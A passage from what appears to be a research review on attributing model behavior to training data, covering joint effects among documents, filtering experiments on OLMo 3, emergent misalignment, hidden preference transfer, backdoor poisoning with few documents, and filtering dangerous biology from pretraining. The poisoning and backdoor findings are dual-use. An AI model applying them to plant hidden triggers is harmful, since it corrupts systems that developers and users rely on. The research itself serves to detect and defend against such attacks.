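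With the three parity equations from earlier, a perfect reasoner has a 100% chance of naming X2 correctly if all three are present and a 50% chance otherwise. If each equation has an even chance of being in the data, the other two are both present a quarter of the time, so adding an equation raises the chance of a correct answer by 12.5 points on average. The best linear formula predicts 75% instead of 100% for all three equations, and 62.5% instead of 50% for any two. It accounts for only 43% of the variance. If ten documents have an effect only when all are present, the average effect of each one is 1/512 of the joint effect.

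Saunshi and colleagues also found a way to estimate, without fitting a linear datamodel, how much one would miss. Researchers train models on pairs of random subsets that overlap to different degrees, multiply the two results from each pair, and record how the average product changes with the overlap. If the examples' effects only add, the relationship is a straight line. Interactions between two examples add a squared term, interactions among three add a cubed term, and so on. The number of training runs needed does not depend on the size of the dataset.

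For almost half of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, a linear datamodel would miss less than a tenth of the mean squared margin. The fit was worst for images close to the boundary between two classes. Measuring the missed part could be a low-compute first check for interactions in a dataset, but it can't identify the documents involved, and a joint effect that rarely appears in random subsets would barely change the measurement.

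The choice of scale helps to explain the good fit. Saunshi and colleagues analyze a behavior whose probability jumps once more than half of a certain set of examples is present. If most of the examples are usually present, removing one has almost no effect, so removing a large group can have an exponentially larger effect than the sum of the individual removals. In a version where the probability rises more gradually, the individual effects add up exactly when measured in log-odds, which behave much like margins.

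A datamodel fitted to random halves of the diluted poison would miss the role of the clean data. Nearly every half contains 50,000 clean examples, give or take a few hundred, so the fit would include no models trained with little clean data. According to the regression formula, the datamodel's weights would add up to about 0.45 for the poisoned examples and 0.02 for the clean ones, but removing either set lowers the trait by more than 0.7. The linear datamodeling score, a common benchmark for attribution, also compares predictions with results on random subsets, so a method could score well on it and still miss such an effect.

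A predictor can be nonlinear. *ModelPred* (2021) trains a neural network to predict a model's weights from its training data. Such a network could represent interactions between documents, but to learn them it would still need training runs in which they appear.

### Dividing the credit for a joint effect

Removing the poison and the clean data separately counts their joint effect twice. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this. The Shapley value of a set is the average change it causes when the sets are added to the training data one at a time in random order.

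With two sets, each gets its separate effect plus half of the interaction. The poisoned set raises the trait by 0.03 if it comes first and by 0.76 if it comes second, an average of 0.40. The clean set raises it by 0 if it comes first and by 0.73 if it comes second, an average of 0.36. The two averages add up to the whole effect, 0.76.

The result changes if Shapley values are calculated for individual examples instead of sets. A random ordering of all 105,000 examples mixes poisoned and clean ones, so there is enough clean data for contrast almost from the beginning. The poisoned data then gets about 95% of the credit and the clean data 5%. Both calculations apply the definition correctly, so a Shapley value is informative only if the groups are sensible.

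Ghorbani and Zou introduced this approach for training data in 2019 as Data Shapley. Calculating exact values requires training a model on every possible subset of the data, so researchers estimate them from a sample of the orders in which the data could be added. More recent versions calculate the values during a single training run. Heo and colleagues point out that these versions measure contributions accumulated during that run, which may differ from the effect of retraining without the data.

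### Simulated training and learned representations

*Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) simulates a training run step by step instead of giving each example a fixed score. In its linear simulator, each training example multiplies the current loss on a test question by one learned number and adds another. If an example halves the loss, two copies reduce a loss of 4 to 2 and then to 1, so the second copy helps less. The simulator can therefore represent redundancy and the order of training.

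But if each of two documents alone leaves the starting loss unchanged, the simulator predicts that any sequence of the two will also leave it unchanged. It therefore can't represent a joint effect in which neither document does anything without the other.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, describe a method called AirRep that scores a whole group at once. They fine-tuned a small language model on each of 10,000 random sets of 1,000 examples and measured its loss on other examples. They then trained a text encoder to predict which of two sets would help more with a given example. The encoder turns each text into a list of numbers. If *s*ᵢ measures how well document *i* matches the test example, the group's score is

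Σᵢαᵢ*s*ᵢ, where αᵢ = exp|*s*ᵢ| / Σⱼexp|*s*ⱼ|.

The weights αᵢ let a few closely related documents count for more than many irrelevant ones. On four datasets, AirRep's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.26 with the results of actual fine-tuning, compared with 0.18 for the best gradient-based method. Without the weights, AirRep's correlation was 0.20. Once trained, AirRep is about 80 times faster than that gradient-based method. Sun and colleagues tested it only on fine-tuning.

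The weights αᵢ are positive and add up to 1, so the group's score is a weighted average of its members' scores and can't be higher than the highest of them. The document linking Russ to Hay and the one linking Hay to Showing therefore can't score higher together than the better one does alone. AirRep does more than add up scores, but it can't represent two documents that help only in combination.

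### Searching for the responsible documents

So far, the group has been known, but an investigator usually has only the behavior and has to find the group. A million documents form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs and 1.7 × 10¹⁷ triples. At a million estimates per second, checking every pair would take six days, and checking every triple would take more than 5,000 years.

Random subsets do not solve this problem. A random half of the data contains all ten documents in a given set only about once in 1,024 draws. Subsets that keep 90% of the data contain all ten 35% of the time, but they make redundancy harder to detect. If either of two documents is enough to cause a behavior, an investigator needs subsets that omit both, and these make up 25% of random halves but only 1% of the larger subsets.

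Scores can guide the search for influential groups. In a linear datamodel, the group of *k* examples with the largest predicted effect is the *k* examples with the highest weights. Ilyas and colleagues used this to look for small sets of training images whose removal would make a classifier get a test image wrong, then retrained to check. For a fifth of the test images they examined, removing fewer than 40 training images was enough. The estimate from the best alternative method was more than 600.

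Basu and colleagues used their second-order formula to search for influential groups. The groups they found scored higher than those chosen by individual influence, but they calculated the scores with the same formula they used for the search, so the comparison doesn't show that removing the groups they found would have a larger effect.

Hu and colleagues found that choosing the examples with the highest individual scores can fail even in linear regression. They recommend removing one example, recalculating all the scores and repeating. This helps with redundancy, because removing one copy of an example raises the scores of the remaining copies. But it takes much more computing, and in the diluted poison it would still remove the poisoned examples first and would not reveal the role of the clean data.

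A search that starts with no documents and repeatedly adds whichever one helps most has the opposite difficulty. With the three parity equations, neither the first nor the second addition improves the answer about X2, so the search has no basis for choosing a document until the last step.

Clustering the documents by source or topic and treating each cluster as a unit also reduces the search. Twenty clusters form 190 pairs, so 211 training runs are enough to test the full dataset, the removal of each cluster and the removal of each pair. This works if the documents behind each part of the joint effect fall in separate clusters. Clustering by topic would probably put the poisoned and clean number lists together because they look alike. Removing that cluster would eliminate the backdoor, but the investigator would not learn that it required two kinds of lists. Clustering by the user's name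 would separate the two kinds.

Clusters can also be too small. Suppose the 100,000 clean examples are spread over 20 clusters of 5,000. According to the regression formula, removing any one cluster lowers the trait by 0.0005 and removing any two lowers it by 0.001, because the remaining clusters provide the same contrast. But adding just one cluster to the poison raises the trait from 0.03 to 0.63. An investigator who only removes clusters would miss this effect.

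None of these methods was tested on the joint effects described earlier in the work discussed here. Basu and colleagues, Heo and colleagues, Ilyas and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues did not try theirs on hidden facts, two-hop questions or diluted poisons, and Clarke and colleagues did not apply an attribution method to their mixtures. The digit classifier from Clarke and colleagues would be a convenient place to start because it is small enough to retrain many times with and without the poison and the clean images. This would give a precise measurement of the interaction to compare with each method's estimate.

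## Whether attribution finds the responsible documents in language models

Researchers can test an attribution method without knowing what caused a behavior. They remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain the model, and check whether the behavior changes more than it does after removing the same number of examples at random. Attribution has passed this test when a distinct set of examples caused the behavior, but it has mostly failed for the ordinary behaviors that models show after fine-tuning.

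### Filtering the fine-tuning data of OLMo 3

In 2026, Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, tried to filter seven behaviors out of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The behaviors were using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, siding with the Chinese government, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. The team fine-tuned the midtrained model with rank-64 LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of a dataset made for OLMo 3's fine-tuning. They tested each behavior with 100 questions.

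They scored the examples with four kinds of methods:

- Influence functions with the EK-FAC approximation.
- A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, here to separate answers that show the habit from answers that don't.
- A comparison of how fine-tuning had shifted the activations on each training example and on questions that bring out the habit.
- A language model acting as a judge, which read each example and rated how much it might encourage the habit.

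The team removed the top 10% of examples for each habit and method and retrained, then did the same with the top 25%. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Refusal was the only habit that filtering clearly reduced. The probe seemed to work for ethical frameworks too, but that retrained model also scored like the mid-trained one on every other habit, so its fine-tuning had probably failed.

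The result for feelings is especially surprising. The model still validated users' feelings as often as before, although only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" along with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". A good method could have removed all of these examples using only a small part of its 10%.

Training on a narrow part of the data still produced most of the habits. A model fine-tuned only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, leaned liberal and presented both sides. It used less bold type and validated feelings less than the model trained on everything, and it refused no more often than before fine-tuning. Adding the high-scoring refusal examples to the coding problems restored the refusals.

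The tests could have missed modest effects. If half of a model's 100 answers show a habit, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and the difference between two such models has a standard error of about 7. The judge was also instructed to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference and hedging, so it may have underrated examples that showed the habit openly. But these instructions can't explain why the other three methods failed.

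### A control in which the cause was known

To check that their methods could work at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which are known to cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it scored highest.

| Method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
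| Random removal | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation shifts | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Removal by known source | 6,000 | 0% |

The judge and the probe passed easily, so their failure on the ordinary habits probably reflects something about those habits. Influence functions barely beat random removal, so their failure elsewhere is less informative. They removed more risky examples than the activation method did but left twice as much misalignment. With 800 answers per model, this difference is too large to be sampling error in the answers, though two training runs can also differ by chance. If the difference is real, some risky examples matter much more than others, and the number a method finds is a poor measure of its success.

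The control was also an easy case, because the harmful examples made up half of the data, came from one source and could cause misalignment on their own. A method that finds them may still miss two sets of examples that have an effect only in combination.

### Three explanations for the failures

The habits may accumulate from many examples, in which case it hardly matters which ones are removed. They may instead belong to an assistant character that the model learned before fine-tuning and that almost any examples of an assistant at work bring out. Rosser and Lee consider both explanations and lean toward the second. The remaining possibility is a joint effect among examples that the methods scored too low to be removed.

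These explanations make different predictions:

| Experiment | Accumulation | Existing character | Joint effect within the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on one narrow part of the data | Weaker habit, depending on the amount of data | Nearly the full habit | Little or no habit |
| Remove more and more examples at random | Gradual decline | Little change while the model still acts as an assistant | Sharp decline once one part becomes too small |
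| Start the mid-trained model's answer in an assistant's style | Little change | Habit appears | Little change |

Suppose fine-tuning raises a habit from 10% to 60% of answers, an increase of 2.6 in log-odds. If the effect is spread evenly across the examples, removing any quarter of them should leave three quarters of that increase, for a rate of about 44%. For the habit of presenting both sides, the researchers removed examples in several steps, and the rate fell equally fast whether they followed the judge's ranking or chose at random. This result fits accumulation but doesn't exclude the second explanation, because a model trained on fewer examples may also be worse at acting as an assistant.

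The other two experiments suggest that most of the habits come from the existing character. Either coding problems or reasoning problems alone brought them out, so the combination was not necessary. The mid-trained model gave a usable assistant's answer only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after fine-tuning. When the researchers started its reasoning with "Okay," or counted only usable answers, it came closer to the fine-tuned model, and for some habits the difference disappeared.

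Refusal and validating feelings don't fit this pattern. The researchers cut off the official fine-tuned model's answers just before a habit appeared and let the mid-trained model continue. The mid-trained model usually showed the habit, but it didn't show these two, so fine-tuning seems to have taught them. Validating feelings is the best candidate for accumulation or a joint effect because, unlike refusal, it was not easy to filter.

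The training data behind a behavior could also be redundant across training stages. OLMo 3's midtraining data included an earlier dataset that the developers reused for fine-tuning, so removing examples from one stage may leave similar ones in the other. The researchers repeated part of the experiment on the model from before midtraining. Removing 10% of the examples reduced the validation of feelings somewhat more than it had after midtraining, as expected if midtraining had also taught the behavior.

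If a habit needs both an assistant character from earlier training and some fine-tuning to bring out that character, the habit is a joint effect of different training stages. Removing fine-tuning examples can't reveal this effect as long as the remaining examples still bring out the character. An informal report from Google DeepMind suggests that stages also combine in larger models, since most of the safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seemed to come from pretraining together with fine-tuning rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning.

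### Objections and an attempted replication

Readers of the post questioned how far the results extend. One said the work does not apply to filtering data for pretraining, when the model has not yet learned an assistant character, and the researchers agreed. Another pointed out that OLMo 3's midtraining resembles fine-tuning, which is why the runs from the earlier version of the model matter.

The most specific challenge was to Rosser and Lee's finding that the model used bold type in as many answers as before after they deleted the bold markers from the training examples. A reader who tried a quick replication with Claude's help found that deleting the markers from the right examples did reduce bold type. According to this reader, the original experiment had changed only the coding data, although the post describes deleting every marker.

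The reader also could not reproduce the starting point. In the original experiment, fine-tuning raised the share of answers with bold type from 29% to 96%, but in the replication the mid-trained model already used bold 69% of the time. The reader used a chat template and possibly different questions, and warned that the replication could be wrong in subtle ways. If the 69% figure is correct, it supports the view that the habit existed before fine-tuning. But the first finding suggests that editing the data can change the habit, so bold type is weak evidence against filtering until someone repeats the experiment carefully.

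### Attributing a concept instead of an answer

When researchers calculate influence on a particular answer, the highest-scoring examples often share words with that answer without sharing the trait the investigator cares about. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the answer with a direction *v* in the model's activations that represents a concept, such as evil. If *a*(*x*) is the list of activations at one layer for a test input *x*, the behavior of interest becomes

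*f*_v = *v*ᵀ*a*(*x*),

and the score of example *k* is ∇*f*_vᵀ*H*⁻¹∇ℓₖ. The rest of the calculation is unchanged, so the scores still assume that effects add.

The team tested Concept Influence on four datasets in which half of the examples were harmless and half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mathematical errors. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on these datasets and ranked the examples. Removing the highest-scoring examples before retraining substantially reduced how evil the model's answers were, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

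Two simpler methods took much less time. One, Vector Filter, measures how far each example's activations point along *v*. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time needed to estimate the inverse Hessian. But Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematical errors, which look nothing like evil answers.

Kowal and colleagues also trained models on only the highest-scoring 10% to 20% of examples. These models often scored higher for evil than models trained on the full dataset. With insecure code, the score on a scale of 0 to 100 rose from about 1 with the full dataset to about 10 with only the selected examples.

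These results supply most of the measurements needed to test for interaction. Training on all the data gives a score of about 1, and training on the selected examples alone gives about 10. If the untrained model and a model trained only on the rest of the data both score near zero, the interaction is about 1 − 10 = −9 points, because the rest of the data suppresses the effect of the selected examples.

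Kowal and colleagues also scored groups of training examples. They grouped the examples by the features they activated in a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active on any given text. For a question about violent revenge, ordinary influence functions pointed to groups about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence pointed to groups about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. Removing groups chosen by Concept Influence also changed the trait more. But each group's score was still the sum of its examples' individual influences, and the researchers leave a principled method for scoring groups to future work.

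Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on ordinary conversations written by volunteers raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of conversations that Vector Filter ranked as safest gave an evil score of 0.8 and the same instruction-following score, so most of the conversations were redundant for teaching the model to follow instructions.

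### Removing data by source

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studied a harmful behavior that nobody had planted. OLMo 2 went through direct preference optimization, a training stage in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked accepted and the other rejected. Before this stage, it refused to write a message spreading lies about a competitor. Afterward, it still refused the plain request but usually complied if the user added a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

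The researchers collected 150 prompts on which the model had changed in this way and averaged the difference between the activations for the new and old answers. They then ranked the 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference in activations between the accepted and rejected answers matched the direction of that average. In many of the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer was harmful and the rejected answer was a refusal.

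Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced the rate of harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs reduced it by 78%. The probe did better than a gradient-based method and a judge at this size, but both outperformed it when the researchers removed the fewest pairs. Ranking the whole dataset with the probe cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient-based method and $500 for the judge.

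Twenty language models had written the answers in these pairs. In a further test, the researchers dropped every pair that contained an answer from any of four models whose accepted answers often ranked near the top. This reduced the harmful behavior by 84%, more than filtering individual pairs did, but it probably also removed much more data. If all twenty models had contributed equally, the filter would have removed about 37% of the pairs instead of 8%, because the chance that neither answer in a pair came from one of the four would be (16/20) × (15/19), or about 63%. Each ranking method also picked a different set of four models. A fair comparison would remove equally large sets of pairs from other models.

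This success is consistent with the OLMo 3 study, where refusal was also the behavior that filtering could change. Here, the dataset contained many pairs that directly taught the model to comply and others that taught it to refuse, so the model's behavior depended on the balance between them. Swapping a pair's answers may have worked better than removing the pair because it both removes a push toward compliance and adds one toward refusal.

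### Tracing misalignment to web documents

A high-scoring document can have the right content and still not produce the behavior. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origins of the characters that models seem to adopt when they become broadly misaligned. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful advice, which made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned, and used sparse autoencoders to find features that this training had strengthened. When they strengthened one feature directly in Gemma 3 27B, without harmful fine-tuning, up to 62% of its answers were misaligned.

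The team then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated such features. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and coercive control, and sarcastic opinion pieces. The models' own pretraining data are not public, so these documents came from another model's data. They show only what kind of text may have shaped the features.

For three features, the researchers turned high-ranking documents into pairs of user requests and assistant answers. When the pairs kept the human author's content and tone, at most 4.6% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, and 32% of the answers in that run were incoherent. When a language model instead wrote new pairs inspired by the same documents, up to 10.8% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned and few were incoherent.

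Both the content and the form contributed. Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time after training on new pairs inspired by random documents, compared with 10.4% for the high-ranking documents under the same training settings. Across models, the high-ranking documents multiplied the odds of a misaligned answer by about 2.3. These experiments show the effect of adding a set of 1,000 documents, but nobody removed the documents from pretraining to see whether the features would still form. The content may also have its effect only because earlier training had already given the model such a character, as the researchers believe.

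### Facts and grammar in pretraining

Checking attribution against a known cause in pretraining requires training models with and without the relevant text. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this with small GPT-2 models and up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed every sentence they could find that contained a certain grammatical construction or linked two entities in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They kept the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, then checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly.

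For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the same construction. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", the figure was 30%, while a simple keyword search found them every time. For facts, the best figures were 35% with one corpus and 26% with Wikipedia.

Removing the sentences also left most of the learned facts intact. The model trained on Wikipedia had learned roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that its data supported well, and 261 of these disappeared when the researchers removed all the sentences they had matched to the facts. Some may have survived because the filter missed a sentence or because the model guessed a common answer. The model may also have combined sentences that each mention only one of a fact's two entities. Of the ten sentences that one influence method ranked highest for each fact lost through filtering, an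 average of 66% mentioned only one entity and 19% mentioned both.

If the method selects a sentence that mentions only Paris, the selection may look like an error, but the sentence could be part of the cause if several examples produced the property together. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because its design assumes that a property comes from particular examples and not from interactions among them. The researchers acknowledge that interactions play a considerable role even in the cases they chose.

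The researchers also saw some documents suppress the effect of others. A model trained on sentences about Warsaw may wrongly name Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic. When the researchers removed those sentences, the model could correctly answer Prague. An investigator tracing the wrong answer would find its cause in accurate sentences about Poland.

### When nearly every example carries a weak signal

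In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied a case where filtering fails even though the researchers know exactly where the trait came from. They told a teacher model to favor a target, such as the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to everyday requests. Even after they removed every reference to the target they could find, models from other families trained on the answers still picked up the preference. Unlike ordinary subliminal learning, this did not require the student and teacher to start from the same model.

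None of the main filters flagged more than 6% of the examples, about the rate at which they flagged clean data. One of these filters was a judge given the target and an explanation of how the researchers had made the data, and it had caught every poisoned example in several other datasets. The preference persisted after filtering and retraining, and it usually persisted when another model reworded every answer.

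A classifier trained on examples of the actual poison sorted data into five classes, clean and four targets, with about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Each example therefore seems to contain a little evidence of the teacher's preference, which suggests that the effect accumulates across examples. But the strength of the preference depended on the share of such examples in the training data, not their number, so clean examples must counteract them. Souly and colleagues had found that backdoors depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share.

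One of the researchers suggested in a comment on the OLMo 3 post that the two studies had found the same effect, in which small features throughout the text strengthen a character that happens to have the trait. One of the OLMo researchers thought it more likely that each answer slightly favors the target in its meaning, and that a real expert on the target could see this. The classifier gives some evidence that single answers contain a signal, but it doesn't show whether a person could recognize it, and Draganov and colleagues did not formally test human reviewers.

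In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues used influence estimates to plan many small changes to training data, and the changes shifted a model's behavior as intended. This is some evidence that influence estimates can predict accumulated effects.

### Removing sets instead of high scorers

Removing high-scoring examples works when a behavior has a concentrated cause, such as risky financial advice or preference pairs that reward compliance. If the behavior disappears, it depended on those examples, but it may have depended just as much on others, as with the clean number lists behind the German backdoor. If the behavior remains, its cause may be spread evenly across the data, be duplicated elsewhere in it, lie in an earlier stage of training, or consist of several parts that attribution scored too low.

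Telling these apart requires a factorial design, in which researchers choose sets of documents and train on every combination of them. Rosser and Lee's refusal experiment on OLMo 3 came close. They tested the model with neither the high-scoring refusal examples nor the coding problems, with the coding problems alone, and with both, and found more refusals only with both. They did not report training on the refusal examples alone. If that produced as many refusals as training on both, the cause would be concentrated in the refusal examples. If it produced few, perhaps because the model first has to learn from the coding problems how to answer as an assistant, there would be a joint effect.

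A full design for three sets, such as coding problems, reasoning problems and ordinary conversations, has eight combinations, one of which is the model before fine-tuning. The other seven each require a training run, repeated a few times to measure chance variation. Each model can answer the test questions for every behavior, so these runs would have covered all seven habits of OLMo 3.

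## What joint effects mean for auditing training data

Attribution starts from a finished model, but an auditor usually has to judge a dataset before anyone trains on it. Most of these audits screen documents one at a time. This can remove explicit content, such as instructions for growing a pathogen, and the auditor can check a random sample by hand to estimate how much remains. But even if a random sample of 3,000 documents contains nothing bad, about one document in 1,000 could still be bad. In a collection of 100 million, that would be 100,000 documents, and Souly and colleagues needed only about 250 to plant a backdoor.

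Even a perfect screen can't show that the remaining documents are harmless as a set, because the same examples may act differently in another mixture. For example, 5,000 number lists taught a model nothing by themselves but gave it a German backdoor when mixed with 100,000 clean lists. The 5,000 lists would pass the screen in both cases. In an October 2026 stress test, Balcells Obeso and colleagues found that data could pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

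### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

The main practical use of such screens is to keep a model from learning dangerous facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology texts that could help someone build a weapon. They had a language model compile a blocklist of terms from about 24,000 relevant documents, then dropped every training document that contained at least two of them. This removed 8.42% of the documents from the main part of pretraining and 9.36% from the final part. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the final part and kept about half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

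The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data, then tested them on weapons-related biology that is harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a second test, in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

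Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic reported a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data cut the model's advantage over guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by about a third.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for removing knowledge than for removing general tendencies, because precise facts come from a small part of the data. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes found that their models became easier to manipulate into bad behavior. The OLMo 3 habits that survived filtering fit the same pattern.

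Documents that pass a filter can still contain fragments of the unwanted subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured how much these fragments matter, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed either whole medical documents (document filtering) or only the medical words and phrases in them (token filtering). After document filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. After token filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Token filtering also damaged the model's knowledge of biology less for the same loss of medical knowledge.

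The difference suggests that scattered fragments together provide a good deal of medical knowledge. This looks more like accumulation than a joint effect. Rathi and Radford mention an early example in which GPT-2 learned some French from short quotations in English web pages.

A joint effect can be easier to prevent than an accumulated one, because a filter only has to remove one necessary piece. Suppose a dangerous conclusion requires three facts, and a filter catches 99% of the documents that state any of them. If ten documents state each fact, the chance that the filter misses at least one document stating a given fact is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, and the chance that this happens for all three facts is about 0.1%. With a hundred documents per fact, these chances rise to 63% and 25%. The calculation assumes that the filter's misses are independent and that a model can learn a fact from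 one document, which is usually too pessimistic. But it also assumes that the facts look dangerous, so it doesn't apply to hints like the distances that identified Paris, which a filter would have no basis for removing.

### Whether the knowledge comes back

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of weapons-related biology, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a trained model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid it, so harmless documents restored knowledge that the model had learned from other documents. The same text restored nothing in the filtered models because they had never learned the material.

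By another measure, filtering is much easier to reverse. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of all tokens, and trained a model with about 1 billion parameters on the rest. After fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about the length of a novel, the model predicted such papers as well as one trained on unfiltered data. Predicting the wording of papers is easier than answering hard questions about their content, which may explain much of the difference from O'Brien and colleagues' result. But the fast recovery also depended on the documents left after filtering, since a model trained only on those 100,000 tokens could barely write a sentence.

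Glarou and Jaggi followed every 50 steps of pretraining with a step of reverse training, which made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This made recovery about 20 times slower.

Filtering offers little protection when the information is in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a paper's abstract and a question about it, the models answered well. A model that can search the web could find such passages itself. Circuit breaking helped when the passage was in the prompt, but no defense the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage.

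None of these experiments directly tested whether a model can infer the removed facts from the remaining documents. O'Brien and colleagues' models scored at chance level, which is indirect evidence that they did not infer those facts, because the test counted correct answers regardless of how the models reached them.

The closest test uses protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models without some or all viral proteins. When they removed only some families of viruses, a model with 650 million parameters got worse mainly at those families. It evidently did not learn enough from the remaining viruses to make up for the missing data.

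Allowed data did partly restore another ability. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, was worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins when its training data excluded those proteins. Fine-tuning on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of its gap to the unfiltered model, although an unfiltered model with the same fine-tuning stayed ahead. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance for less than $80 of computing. These results come from one training run per model.

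*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes a design that researchers could adapt to test whether a model infers removed facts from the remaining text. It continues training an English model on different versions of a Persian text collection. One version lacks the sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a fact (0.61% of the collection), another lacks every sentence that mentions the subject (8.50%), and a control lacks random sentences (7.79%). The English data still contain the facts, so this design tests transfer between languages. If researchers also removed the facts from the English data, and the model could still recall them after training on the first version but not the second, it would probably have inferred them from sentences that mention the subject but not the object.

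The practical case for filtering precise knowledge is strong for models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford found in their experiments that filtering also became more effective as models got larger, and so did Maiwald and colleagues. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

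Models could also become better at inferring removed information from the harmless documents that remain. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at inferring hidden facts, and models have since become much better at chaining facts without writing out the steps. O'Brien and colleagues also scored their models' answers without letting them reason first, whereas a current model can write pages of reasoning that combine what it knows. Rathi and Radford see an advantage in this because long reasoning gives a monitor more chances to notice a dangerous request. These experiments provide little evidence either way about the leading models of late 2026.

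### Reading documents together

The easiest way to look for joint effects is to read related documents together. Someone who read all 90 questions whose answers match Hitler's biography would probably recognize him. But a random sample of 150 examples from the full dataset of 3,090 would contain only about four of them. If a collection of a million documents is split randomly into batches of 1,000, two particular documents have a 0.1% chance of being in the same batch. An auditor therefore has to group documents by something they share. Grouping by names would bring together the two documents about Russ and Hay, because both mention Hay.

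In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can predict the effects of training on a dataset by reading it. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and recorded which of 16 kinds of misbehavior, such as flattery or deception, became more common. In their forecasting system, GPT-5 could search all 1,000 examples in a dataset and typically read 100 to 200 before writing a report. A language model then scored how consistently and broadly the data encouraged misbehavior. A simple statistical formula combined these scores with how common each misbehavior was after other training runs and how often the model showed it before training.

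Given one case in which misbehavior increased and one in which it did not, the system gave the first a higher probability about 80% of the time. Leading models that made the forecast directly reached 65% at best. On a test with equal numbers of both cases, the system was right 69.7% of the time. In the original test set, misbehavior increased in only 22% of cases. If the system misclassifies both kinds of case at the same rate, about 39% of its warnings on that set would be correct.

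The benchmark included mixtures in which 10% to 50% of the examples were harmful and the rest came from ordinary training data. It did not include sets of examples that are harmful only in combination. Reading the examples also can't help when they show no visible sign of harm, as with number lists. In one study of backdoors, language models acting as auditors had low precision, so many of the examples they flagged were harmless.

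Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to clean real chat data before fine-tuning. This reduced misbehavior on multiple-choice questions in most cases, but the benefit was unclear in open-ended conversations. A smaller dataset is not necessarily safer, since deleting a random half of the data gave the worst multiple-choice results of the four approaches they compared for three of four models.

### Training a small model on the mixture

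An auditor can test a mixture more directly by training a small proxy for the intended model on it. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a proxy with a hundredth of the parameters takes about 1% of the compute to train on the full dataset.

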